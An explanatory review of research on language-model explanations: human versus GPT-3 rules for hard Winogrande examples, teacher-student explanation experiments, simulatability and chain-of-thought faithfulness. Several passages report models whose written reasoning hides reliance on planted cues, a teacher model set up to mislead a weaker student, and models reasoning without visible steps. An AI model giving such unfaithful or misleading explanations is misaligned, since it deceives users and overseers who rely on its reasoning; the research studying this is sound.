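# Peter Hase and Swarnadeep Saha on explaining hard examples and on language models as teachers

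## The two studies and the ideas they rest on

Given a question and its answer, a large language model can write a fluent sentence or two explaining why the answer is right. Researchers have spent some years studying how useful these explanations are to the people and programs that read them. Swarnadeep Saha, Peter Hase and colleagues at the University of North Carolina (UNC) at Chapel Hill contributed two studies on this question.

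*Are Hard Examples also Harder to Explain?* (Saha, Hase and colleagues, 2022) compared explanations by people with explanations by OpenAI's language model GPT-3. GPT-3's explanations were much worse than people's on examples that a trained classifier tends to get wrong. *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023) gave a stronger model's explanations to a weaker model. The explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy, but lowered it when the researchers set up the stronger model to mislead. The 2022 paper appeared at EMNLP, a natural language processing conference, and the 2023 paper at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Saha is the first author of both papers, and Mohit Bansal, who supervised Hase's doctorate at UNC, is the last. Nazneen Rajani of the AI company Hugging Face also worked on the 2022 paper.

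Hase left the AI company Anthropic after a residency. He is now a Senior Science Associate at Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, and a Visiting Research Scientist at Stanford University. Saha's most recent listed post is at Meta.

### Prompting, chain of thought and post-hoc explanation

In both studies, the explaining models learned their task through few-shot prompting, with no further training. The researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt, added a new question at the end, and let the model continue the pattern. One example from the 2023 study is a word problem: Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, so how many did she sell altogether? The worked answer calculates 24 clips for May, adds 48 and 24, and ends with 72. A model given several such examples tends to write out its own steps before it answers the next problem.

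A chain of thought is the series of reasoning steps a model writes before its answer. A post-hoc explanation comes after the explainer already has the answer. In the 2023 study, Saha and colleagues write the first as "Y. So the answer is X" and the second as "The answer is X because Y." The order matters because each word a language model writes depends on the words before it, so reasoning can shape the answer only if it comes first.

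All the explanations in the 2022 study are post-hoc. People and GPT-3 were given the gold label, the answer the dataset records as correct, and had to explain why the example has that label. GPT-3 had to do this even when it would have predicted a different answer. The 2023 study mainly uses chains of thought.

### Acceptable, faithful, useful

One can judge an explanation by whether a reader finds it acceptable, whether it is faithful (reflects how the model actually reached its answer), and whether it helps someone else solve the task. A single short explanation can have some of these qualities and lack others.

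One question in the 2023 prompts is whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. Suppose the prompt also includes a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is yes, and the model answers yes because of this remark. Its written reasoning, however, mentions only that Caesar had three children and Genghis Khan sixteen, and that geneticists have traced the DNA of many living men to Genghis Khan. Most readers would accept this reasoning, and a weaker model that lacked those facts would probably do better after reading it, but it is a false account of why the model answered yes. If the model had written that it was deferring to a professor, the explanation would have been faithful but would have taught readers nothing about the descendants of Genghis Khan.

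The example is invented, but researchers plant cues of this kind to test models. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used a set of cues that made gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, change its answer on 35% of general-knowledge questions on average. They describe chain-of-thought reasoning as well known to be unfaithful, and cite earlier work in which models used evidence selectively to reach a conclusion that seemed fixed in advance. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. The written steps may then show less of what produced the answer.

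The 2022 study tests whether people find explanations acceptable. Saha and colleagues say in its limitations section that human raters judged the explanations and nobody compared them with GPT-3's own decisions. The 2023 study tests whether explanations are useful, as measured by the weaker model's accuracy. Its researchers also note that a prediction may be unfaithful to the reasoning steps before it, even when those steps accompany better answers. Neither study shows whether a model's explanation reflects its actual reasons.

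### Simulatability and label leakage

Hase had worked on that harder question in 2020. Nobody has a full record of a model's reasoning to check an explanation against, so researchers often use a behavioural test instead. A model is simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. If an explanation improves those predictions, it has presumably conveyed something true about how the model works.

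Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran such tests on 32 trained undergraduates and collected more than 2,100 responses. In forward simulation, a user sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the user sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, and predicts the model's output for an altered version of the input. Hase and Bansal first measured how well users predicted the model's outputs from examples without explanations, then showed them explanations and measured again. For the forward test, they kept the explained examples separate from the test examples so that an explanation could not reveal the answer. They also balanced the data between correct and incorrect model outputs so that users could not do well by working out the true label and ignoring the model.

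Few of the five explanation methods clearly helped users. LIME, which estimates how much each input feature contributed to the model's output, raised users' accuracy by about 11 points on tables of personal data. A method that compares an input with similar known cases raised accuracy by 9.5 points in the counterfactual test. A combination of several methods earned some of the best ratings from users but produced no clear improvement. Users' ratings did not appear to predict how much an explanation helped them in the counterfactual test, which is a reason to be careful with studies that rely on ratings alone.

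Algorithms generated these explanations, which consisted of feature weights, rules and similar cases. Explanations in ordinary sentences have a further problem called label leakage, which means that the explanation gives the answer away. For a question about what marathon runners who push themselves too hard are prone to, one model generated the explanation "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". A reader can use this to pick "exhaustion" from the options without learning much about the model.

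Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a score that allows for this. A second model, the simulator, learns to predict the answers of the model under study. On every test example it makes a prediction from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. The effect of the explanation is 1 if the simulator is right with both but wrong with the question alone, −1 if the reverse holds, and 0 otherwise. An example counts as leaking if the simulator gets the answer from the explanation alone. The researchers average the effect over the leaking examples (LAS₁) and over the non-leaking examples (LAS₀), and give both groups equal weight:

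LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Weighting the groups equally makes a difference when one is much larger. Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise the simulator's accuracy by 10 points, while the other 20 lower it by 10. The overall gain is 6 points, but the LAS score is 0.

As measured with the simulator, people's own explanations leaked about 85% of the time on commonsense questions and about 97% on questions of logical inference. Hase and colleagues did not regard leakage as a fault in itself, but it can hide faults. On the inference questions, one model's explanations let the simulator predict almost 94% of that model's answers, yet their LAS score was about −16 points because the explanations that did not leak tended to mislead it.

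The researchers also had crowd workers rate explanations on a five-point scale. The ratings did not correlate well with LAS, and their strongest predictor was whether the explanation gave away the answer. The 2022 study also collected ratings from crowd workers, but it restricted the format of the explanations to account for this finding. Every explanation had to be an if-then rule with placeholders, such as "If X is larger than Y, then X does not fit in Y", and the people who wrote the rules could not name the answer options. Raters therefore had less opportunity to reward an explanation for repeating the label.

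Researchers still use simulatability in 2026, and they now also train models to improve it. Hase and Potts reward a model for chains of thought that let a simulator predict the model's answer to an altered question. They compare this simulator with one that sees the model's original answer but no reasoning, to count only what the reasoning adds. Training improved the detection of planted cues by 35 points but the prediction of answers to more general altered questions by only 2. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that a language model acting as the simulator can bypass the explanation it receives. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the simulator receives only explanations that point to features of the input, because free text could leak the predicted label.

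### Teacher and student in the 2023 study

The 2023 study measures whether a student model gives the correct answer, rather than simulatability, which is how well a simulator predicts another model's answer, right or wrong. A clear and faithful explanation of a mistake would help a simulator predict that mistake, but it would make a student less likely to answer correctly.

In the study by Saha and colleagues, the teacher, a model or a person, writes an explanation, and the student, a model, reads it before answering. A teacher model and its student both start from a prompt with four to eight worked examples, each with an explanation written by a person. If the teacher does not intervene on a question, the student writes its own explanation and then its answer. If the teacher intervenes, its explanation replaces the student's, and the student writes only the answer. Nothing else in the prompt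 changes, so the researchers can attribute any change in accuracy to the explanation. For comparison, they also use as teachers the crowd workers who had written the explanations in the datasets, without a particular student in mind.

The intervention budget is the share of questions on which the teacher may intervene. The budget ranges from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. The student relies only on its own explanations at 0% and only on the teacher's at 100%.

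Without a limit, the teacher could explain everything and would not have to choose, so the researchers count every explanation it sends against a budget. They take the idea from Rational Speech Acts theory, which treats communication as something that takes effort and is worthwhile only if it furthers a goal. They also have human learners in mind, for whom a tutor's efficiency matters. With a budget of 20%, a good teacher should use its explanations on questions that the student would otherwise get wrong, so it has to estimate what the student can already do. A long explanation counts the same as a short one, which the researchers acknowledge is a simplification, and explanations that the teacher writes for its own use don't count at all. Because the budget covers only messages sent, it is a poor guide to the amount of computation used.

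In another part of the study, the teacher explains a few questions but is not allowed to help with the test questions. The researchers add the explained questions to the student's prompt as worked examples, and the student then answers the test questions on its own. This tests whether the explanations also help the student with questions the teacher did not explain.

The models come from two openly available families, Flan-T5 (Large and XL) and LLaMA (7, 13 and 65 billion parameters). Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts in training, and the smallest model, Flan-T5 Large, has 780 million of them. The researchers treat the model with more parameters as the stronger one, and in the main experiments the teacher and student come from the same family.

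They use three datasets. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that leave the necessary steps unstated. In a typical one, about Genghis Khan and Julius Caesar, a reader has to realise that the answer depends on how many descendants each has. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, and the accompanying explanations give facts for the correct option and against the others. GSM8k consists of multi-step maths word problems, like the one about Natalia's clips.

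For StrategyQA and CommonsenseQA, the researchers checked up to 100 explanations by hand to confirm that none explicitly leaked the answer. This is a looser standard than the one Hase used in 2020, under which an explanation leaks if a reader can infer the answer from it alone. One CommonsenseQA explanation in the study's sample prompt affirms the correct option and then dismisses the other four. A student could choose correctly from such an explanation without reading the question, which may account for some of the gain from human explanations on that dataset.

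The problem is more obvious on GSM8k, because the last step of the reasoning is the answer. If the teacher sent the whole solution to the question about the clips, it would give the student the answer, 72. The teacher therefore sends only the first step, that Natalia sold 48/2 = 24 clips in May, and the student has to work out that the two months must be added, then add them.

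## Human ratings of explanations for easy and hard examples

Saha and colleagues used Data Maps to decide which examples were easy and which were hard. This method, which Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues introduced in *Dataset Cartography* (2020), measures how a classifier behaves on each example while it is learning the task. Saha and colleagues did not ask people to judge difficulty because they considered such judgements subjective and difficult to turn into a ranking.

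### Measuring hardness with Data Maps

A classifier goes through its training data several times, and each pass is an epoch. At the end of every epoch, the researchers record the probability that the classifier gives to the gold label. If these probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_E for E epochs, the confidence μ is their mean and the variability σ is their standard deviation:

μ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_E) / E

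σ = √( [(p₁ − μ)² + (p₂ − μ)² + … + (p_E − μ)²] / E )

Here are three invented examples with three epochs each:

| Probability of the gold label | Confidence | Variability | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.08 | easy to learn |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.08 | hard to learn |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.33 | ambiguous |

For the ambiguous example, the differences from the mean are −0.4, 0 and 0.4. Their squares add up to 0.32, a third of that is about 0.107, and the square root is about 0.33. The easy and hard examples have the same variability because the probability changed by the same small amount in both. Only the confidence shows that the classifier was right about the easy example and wrong about the hard one.

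Saha and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on the Winogrande dataset and ranked the training examples by confidence. They did not collect a separate set of ambiguous examples, because the most ambiguous were typically also among the hardest.

### How people and GPT-3 wrote the rules

Each Winogrande question is a sentence with a blank and two options, and choosing between them takes common sense. In one, some documents do not fit in their files because "the _ were too large", and the answer is "documents". The if-then rule about X being larger than Y explains this answer and the answers to many other questions about things that do not fit.

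Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote such rules for the 500 easiest examples, the 500 hardest and 100 of medium hardness. They first had to pass a test on the task, and the web page enforced the ban on naming the options. Winogrande has about 40,000 training examples, so each set of 500 is a little over 1% of the data.

The researchers randomly split each set of 500 examples into 400 for retrieval and 100 for testing. For each test example, they retrieved the five most similar sentences from the 400 and put them, with their human-written rules, in a prompt for GPT-3 (text-davinci-002, 175 billion parameters). They then added the test sentence, its two options, the gold label and the question "why?", and GPT-3 wrote a rule.

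Three crowd workers compared each GPT-3 rule with the human rule for the same sentence, and the majority decided. They judged grammaticality, supportiveness (whether the rule, with the options substituted for X and Y, explains why the example has its label) and generalizability (whether the rule also applies to similar examples). No worker judged a rule they had written.

### What the raters preferred

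Each comparison scored 1 if the human rule won, −1 if GPT-3's won and 0 for a tie, so the average score is people's lead over GPT-3. GPT-3's grammar matched people's to within 10 percentage points at every level of hardness. On easy and medium examples, people led by 20 points in generalizability and had no significant lead in supportiveness. On hard examples, they led by 38 points in generalizability and 40 in supportiveness.

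In one easy example, Katrina could afford a new car and Monica could not, since "_ had a high paying job". GPT-3's rule was that if X has a better-paid job than Y, X would have more money for a new car. This rule supports the label but covers only cars, while the human rule covers more cases because it is about "expensive purchases".

In one hard sentence, people try to get a bookcase through a door, but "the _ was not narrow enough". The gold label is the bookcase. GPT-3 wrote the rule "If X is not narrow enough, then Y can't get through." With the bookcase as X, the rule means that the door can't get through. The label is clearly correct, so the error is in GPT-3's explanation.

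GPT-3 failed like this on only some of the hard examples. Raters found the human rule more supportive in just over 46% of the comparisons. That was a lead of 40 points, so they must have preferred GPT-3's explanation in about 6% and rated nearly half as ties.

The examples in the prompt also affected GPT-3's rules for easy sentences. The rules became less supportive when the researchers halved the retrieval pool from 400 examples to 200 of the same average hardness, probably because the prompt examples were less similar to the test sentence. The rules were also better with a pool of easy examples than with a pool of hard ones.

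For hard sentences, the hardness of the pool made no significant difference. Rules written with the hard pool won 20% of the comparisons on supportiveness and lost 18%. On generalizability they won 33% and lost 25%. Saha and colleagues suggest that the rules for hard sentences were too poor for the prompt to matter much. The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect, because with only 100 sentences, the 8-point difference in generalizability has a margin of error of about 15 points.

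People found the hard examples difficult too. When raters judged the human-written rules on their own, they found only about two thirds of those for hard examples acceptably generalizable, a lower share than for easy ones. The study shows that GPT-3's rules fell further behind people's as the examples got harder, but not how many were good enough to use, because raters only compared them with other rules.

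### What makes an example hard

A classifier can give the gold label a low probability because the question is difficult, because both options are reasonable, or because the label is wrong. Swayamdipta and colleagues found all three kinds among the low-confidence examples in Winogrande. In one example, Jason got into a deep financial hole, unlike Joel, because "_ managed their fortune poorly". The gold label is Joel, but the correct answer is clearly Jason.

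They also tested the link between low confidence and wrong labels directly. They switched the labels of easy examples making up 1% of the training data and retrained the classifier. Its confidence on those examples fell. They then used confidence to look for wrong labels in the original data, and flagged 31 of the 40,000 examples. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels, and found that 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others.

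Even if all 31 were among the 500 hardest, they would be only 6% of that set, too few to explain a 40-point lead. But the 13% shows that there are flawed examples beyond those 31, and they are probably more common at the hard end of the ranking than elsewhere.

To address this problem, Saha and colleagues asked the people writing the rules whether they agreed with each label, and discarded the examples where the writers disagreed. This should have removed many of the outright mistakes, but the instructions told the writers that wrong answers were very rare, which may have made them reluctant to disagree.

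Discarding these examples also gave people an advantage, because no human writer had to defend a label they rejected, while GPT-3 had to explain every remaining label, including any it would have got wrong. In another hard sentence, Helen is curious about how a ball broke a window, "because the _ was hard". The gold label is the window, since it is surprising that a ball could break a hard window. GPT-3's rule was that a hard object is likely to break a softer one it hits, which supports choosing the ball. GPT-3 seems to have misread the sentence, and the ratings do not distinguish misreading a sentence from understanding the answer but explaining it badly.

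Raters also agreed less about hard examples. Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, fell from 0.51 to 0.43 for supportiveness and from 0.45 to 0.37 for generalizability, but hardly changed for grammaticality (0.63 and 0.61). Random disagreement is unlikely to explain the results, because it would tend to shrink a lead rather than create one. But the size of the lead in generalizability depends on a standard that raters applied quite differently.

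Another objection is that RoBERTa determined which examples were hard, but GPT-3 explained them. Saha and colleagues reply that the easiest examples for one model are very unlikely to be the hardest for the other, and that people struggled with the same examples. This rules out a reversed ranking, but the two rankings could still differ considerably. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that an example can move from one region of the map to another when the classifier changes, even between similar models.

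Hase later studied how well different measures of difficulty agree. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, mainly asked whether models that learn from easy questions also do well on hard ones. To separate easy from hard they used seven measures:

- the school grade a question is meant for
- an expert's rating of its difficulty
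- the kind of thinking it requires, from remembering a fact to evaluating an argument
- the length of the question
- the length of the answer
- the number of reasoning steps
- a model-based measure called minimum description length

Minimum description length, like the confidence score in Data Maps, averages the probability of the correct answer, but over models trained on increasing amounts of data (from 5 to 900 examples) instead of over epochs.

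Language models did worse on harder questions by almost every measure of difficulty, so each measure seems to capture something real, but the measures correlated only weakly with one another. In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Hase said that this could be noise, but he preferred the explanation that questions are hard in different ways. A question may need difficult reasoning about common knowledge, or easy reasoning about a specialist subject. The 2022 study's result concerns examples that are hard for a trained classifier, so it might not hold for examples that are hard by school grade or number of reasoning steps.

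Winogrande was not among the datasets in that paper, but Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, included it. They estimated the difficulty of 1,267 Winogrande questions from the answers of 5,000 language models, which depends much less on the quirks of any one model. Their formula gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

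A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. When people judged which of two Winogrande questions was harder, they agreed with the ranking by difficulty for models on 73.4% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Difficulty for models only partly matches difficulty for people on this task.

Cui and colleagues then had a language model propose reasons why some questions are harder. On Winogrande, questions that depend on an unstated step in a chain of causes were about 0.9 units harder, enough to reduce a 50% chance of a correct answer to about 29%. But all the proposed reasons together predicted only 9% of the variation in difficulty among new questions. On the maths dataset GSM8K, the largest main effect came from flawed reference answers. About 1% of the questions had one, and these appeared 3.7 units harder, which would reduce a 50%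 chance to about 2%. A researcher who picks the hardest questions in a dataset without checking the labels will pick many with flawed reference answers.

### Newer models and the question of faithfulness

GPT-3's scores describe a model from 2022 and don't show how well a model from 2026 would explain the same sentences. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) asked four newer models for if-then rules and other kinds of explanation, but they did not repeat the 2022 comparison. The models classified images and explained their own answers, and another language model did the scoring. Accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.1% as the required explanations became more formal.

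Much of the newer work studies faithfulness, which ratings do not measure. Hase co-authored *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a study of models trained to reason at length before they answer. Jia and Mu cite it in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) for the finding that such models acknowledge relying on a planted hint less than 20% of the time.

Jia and Mu's own experiment tested whether models rely more on their chain of thought when tasks are harder. They put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. If the model still reached the right answer, it had not depended on that step. With Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on a test of general and academic knowledge, and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The kind of error differed between datasets, but the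 pattern held when they used the same kind throughout. A second small model showed the same trend, and a third, trained for reasoning, showed a weaker one. The models seem to rely on their written steps mainly when they cannot solve the problem without them. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) suggests the same for clinical questions, although only 23 of its questions were hard.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) reports the opposite trend, with more unfaithful reasoning on harder problems. It found unfaithful reasoning in 23% of correct answers and 52% of wrong ones. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between faithfulness and correctness, but less faithful answers did go with greater uncertainty. Different definitions of faithfulness probably explain part of the conflict. Jia and Mu measure whether the answer depends on the written steps, which they note is different from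 whether the steps reflect the model's internal computation. A model could follow its written steps closely on a hard problem and still leave out why it wrote them. It is still unclear whether explanations become less faithful as questions get harder.

There is better evidence that models' explanations of their own answers contain some truth. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with a version of the simulatability test that Hase used in 2020. A model might judge from a short profile whether a patient has heart disease, and explain its answer. Other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

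(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the score is 6/20, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations helped predictors more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those other models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outside observer lacks.

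Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, saying it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. A rater who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to rate the explanation poorly.

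## Student accuracy when a stronger model explains

In their 2023 study, Saha and colleagues measure the student's accuracy instead of relying on raters' judgements. Four of their experiments test whether a teacher can raise that accuracy.

### Explaining randomly chosen questions

In the first experiment, the teacher explains questions picked at random. The table shows the student's accuracy on StrategyQA at budgets of 0% and 100%. Guessing would give about 50%.

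| Student | Teacher | Student's own explanations | Teacher's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Large | Flan-T5 XL | 58.5% | 63.0% |
| Flan-T5 Large | people | 58.5% | 82.0% |
| Flan-T5 XL | Flan-T5 Large | 68.1% | 61.9% |
| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 65B | 61.1% | 69.4% |
| LLaMA 7B | people | 61.1% | 81.2% |
| LLaMA 65B | LLaMA 7B | 77.6% | 69.1% |

Flan-T5 Large, the student, started 9.6 points behind its teacher, Flan-T5 XL, and gained 4.5 points from the teacher's explanations, closing about half of the gap. A smaller model's explanations made a larger student worse. With LLaMA, accuracy fell by about 8 points when the smaller model wrote the explanation for the larger one, and by about the same amount when the smaller model answered from the larger one's explanation. Writing the explanation and drawing the answer from it seem to matter equally.

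People's explanations helped far more, but the comparison is uneven. People explained answers they knew were correct, while the teacher model had to solve each question first, and any mistake it made carried over into its explanation.

The pattern was similar on the other datasets. On GSM8k, where the teacher gives only the first step, LLaMA 7B solved 9.6% of the problems on its own, 12.3% with first steps from LLaMA 13B and 21.1% with first steps from people. On CommonsenseQA, Flan-T5 Large rose from 84.8% to 89.7% with a larger model's explanations. Flan-T5 XL already scored 92.4% and did not improve even with people's explanations. The best of the newer models in *TeachBench* (2026) raised a student model's score by 7.6 points, a similar gain, though on different material.

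In these experiments, the student did better with a stronger teacher. Flan-T5 Large reached 67.0% accuracy on StrategyQA with explanations from LLaMA 65B, 4 points higher than with explanations from Flan-T5 XL. This may no longer hold for models trained to reason at length. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) cut off the written reasoning of 12 open models at various points and had two small models continue from there. They scored each large model by the small models' average accuracy across all cut-off points.

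More accurate models tended to score lower on how much their reasoning helped, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate, gpt-oss-120b, came eleventh. Mistakes in the reasoning cannot explain this, because Roytburg and colleagues used only problems that all the large models had solved. Differences in length do not explain it either, and the ranking changed little when they removed the parts of the reasoning in which the answer had already appeared. One plausible reason is that training rewards these models for a correct final answer, so they can leave out steps that a weaker reader needs. But the tendency is weak. Kimi-K2-Thinking, third in accuracy, had the highest score, and DeepSeek-R1, fourth in accuracy, had the third highest.

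### Choosing which questions to explain

To decide where a limited budget is best spent, Saha and colleagues have the teacher model simulate the student twice.

The first prompt contains a few questions with the student's own explanations and answers. The teacher continues the pattern for a new question, writing the explanation and answer that the student would probably give. The second prompt contains the teacher's explanations and the answers that the student gave after reading them. Here the teacher adds its explanation of the new question and predicts only the student's answer. Each simulation gives a probability for the gold label, which serves as an estimate of the student's confidence in it. The expected utility of an intervention is the difference:

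expected utility = confidence after intervention − confidence before intervention

Here are three invented questions:

| Question | Confidence before | Confidence after | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.40 |

A teacher that can explain only one question should choose A. The student will probably get B right without an explanation, and explaining C would probably turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The teacher needs both confidences to rank the questions correctly. If it used only the confidence after intervention, it would start with B. If it used only the confidence before intervention, starting with the lowest, it would explain C second.

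When Flan-T5 XL taught Flan-T5 Large on StrategyQA, ranking questions by expected utility gave the student 67.8% accuracy at a 20% budget, compared with 60.4% for random choice. Explaining the questions on which the teacher was most confident gave only 58.7%, because that ranking ignores the student. With expected utility, accuracy peaked at 71.3% at a 40% budget, then fell to 63.0% at 100%, where the teacher must also explain questions like C.

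Saha and colleagues also calculated the true utility from the student's actual confidence with each explanation. With this measure, student accuracy was 76.6% at a 20% budget, so the teacher's simulation of the student was far from perfect.

### The ranking without gold labels

A weakness of these results is that the teacher needs the answer key to rank the questions, because it calculates the student's confidence in the gold label. Questions that are still open have no answer key.

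The answer key lets the teacher avoid sending its own mistakes. If the teacher's explanation points to the wrong answer, the simulated student gives the correct answer a low probability after reading it, and the question drops to the bottom of the ranking. The procedure therefore partly selects whichever explanation, the student's or the teacher's, leads to the right answer. That can raise accuracy a lot even if the teacher has no insight into the student. If two models each answered about 60% of questions correctly, independently of each other, at least one would be right on 84% of them (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), and someone with the answer key could pick the correct answer each time. This selection also helps explain how the student reached 71.3% when the teacher's own accuracy was 68.1%.

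Saha and colleagues anticipated the problem and repeated the experiment without gold labels, treating the teacher's answer as the correct one. These are the results for the Flan-T5 pair at a 20% budget:

| How the teacher chooses questions | With gold labels | Without gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| Lowest expected confidence before intervention | 64.2% | 62.6% |
| Highest expected confidence after intervention | 64.8% | 61.9% |
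| Expected utility | 67.8% | 62.3% |

For this pair, the lead over random choice shrinks from 7.4 points to 1.9 without the labels, so most of the original gain depended on them. The simpler rankings then do about as well as expected utility.

LLaMA 65B did better as a teacher of LLaMA 7B. Without gold labels, choosing questions by expected utility gave the student 66.2% accuracy at a 20% budget, compared with 62.3% for random choice and 66.5% for expected utility with the labels. LLaMA 65B answers 78% of the questions correctly, so its answers are a better substitute for the labels than those of Flan-T5 XL. Saha and colleagues report a statistically significant gain of 5 points (p = 0.02), which matches the rise from the student's unaided accuracy of 61.1%. The gain over random choice is 3.9 points. This is the study's best evidence that a model can pick useful questions to explain without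 being given the answers. However, the results for this pair do not include the simpler rankings, so simulating the student both before and after the intervention may have been unnecessary.

Gold labels matter most when the teacher is weaker than the student. When Flan-T5 Large used expected utility to choose which questions to explain, it raised the accuracy of Flan-T5 XL from 68.1% to 70.9% by explaining 20% of them and to 72.6% by explaining 60%. Explaining randomly chosen questions lowered the student's accuracy. Saha and colleagues concluded that weaker models can teach stronger ones, but they showed this only for a teacher with gold labels. A weak teacher that relied on its own answers would often try to correct a student that was right.

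Newer models may infer what a learner knows without a special procedure. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) had 12 models teach a learner who moves down a map of connected circles and collects points. The learner knows only some of the connections. The model sees the whole map and the learner's path, and may reveal one connection. In one example, the learner scores 4 points and ends on a circle worth 1, although a neighbouring circle was worth 3. The learner presumably did not know the connection to that circle, and revealing it raises the score to 6.

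Much as with expected utility, the best choice in this task depends on the learner's score after the hint minus the score before it, averaged over everything the learner might already know. This rule described most models' choices better than shortcuts such as pointing to the circles with the most points. Harootonian and colleagues caution that a good fit does not prove that a model infers the learner's knowledge, since a well-learned shortcut could produce the same choices. They also had models think about the learner as a separate step, by first marking three connections that the learner probably did not know. The models marked sensible ones, but their teaching did not reliably improve afterwards and sometimes got worse.

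### Personalized explanations

The third experiment keeps the ranking by expected utility, with gold labels, and changes how the teacher writes explanations. An ordinary teacher's prompt contains randomly chosen human explanations. For the personalized teacher, Saha and colleagues choose questions that the student got wrong with its own explanation and right with a human one, and they include both explanations in the prompt.

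One question was whether Narcan would have prevented Amy Winehouse's death. In its ordinary explanation, LLaMA 65B described Winehouse as a British singer who died of alcohol poisoning in 2011, and Narcan as a brand name for naloxone, a drug for opioid overdoses. LLaMA 7B then wrongly answered yes. The personalized explanation was only that Narcan reverses opioid overdoses and that alcohol poisoning killed Winehouse. With that explanation, LLaMA 7B correctly answered no. Both explanations contain the relevant facts, but the personalized one omits unnecessary details. Saha and colleagues found the personalized explanations generally shorter, simpler and more direct.

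An explanation can be helpful without being accurate. Another question was whether Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, can tell a university that a student has herpes. The personalized explanation led to the correct answer, no, by claiming that the organisation has no access to the student's medical records. That claim is doubtful, since Planned Parenthood treats patients.

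At a 20% budget, personalization raised average accuracy slightly, by 2.4 points with LLaMA 7B (from 66.5% to 68.9%) and by 1.5 points with Flan-T5. Both LLaMA figures had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points across repeated runs, so the size of that gain is uncertain. At a 100% budget, every question gets an explanation, so the ranking has no effect. The two kinds of explanation then produced similar accuracy (69.6% and 69.4% with LLaMA, 62.7% and 63.0% with Flan-T5), so any advantage was limited to the questions that the ranking put first.

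It is also unclear how far the explanations were tailored to the particular student. The examples in the personalized prompt had all corrected a mistake, while those in the ordinary prompt were chosen at random, so the personalized prompt may have contained explanations that were better for any student. A comparison with a prompt built from a different student's mistakes would have helped to test this.

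Even so, the published paper is subtitled *Teacher Explanations Improve Student Performance via Personalization*. The first version, which Saha and colleagues posted in June 2023, had "Theory of Mind" in place of "Personalization". Theory of mind is a psychology term for the ability to work out what others know and believe. The new wording implies less about what goes on in the model, but it still highlights one of the weaker results.

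It is also unclear whether personalization helps people. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) calls it an open question whether explanations written for a student's particular error add anything to the generic ones in tutoring software. Hase still argues for tailoring in *Research Statement*, but with the aim of making explanations more faithful. He proposes that models use theory of mind to adapt explanations to the recipient, so that they mention the factors behind a decision that a person would expect or find surprising.

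### Questions that the teacher did not explain

In the fourth experiment, the teacher explains only the worked examples in the student's prompt, not the questions the student has to answer. In each of five rounds, Saha and colleagues add two more StrategyQA questions with explanations by LLaMA 65B to the prompt, and LLaMA 7B then answers new questions alone. For comparison, they also run the test with examples without explanations and with examples containing the student's own explanations and answers.

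| Explanations in the examples | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 56.0% | 59.0% | 57.4% | 57.9% |
| Student's own | 56.1% | 55.3% | 54.2% | 53.9% | 53.9% |
| Teacher's | 55.7% | 60.8% | 60.0% | 59.8% | 61.6% |

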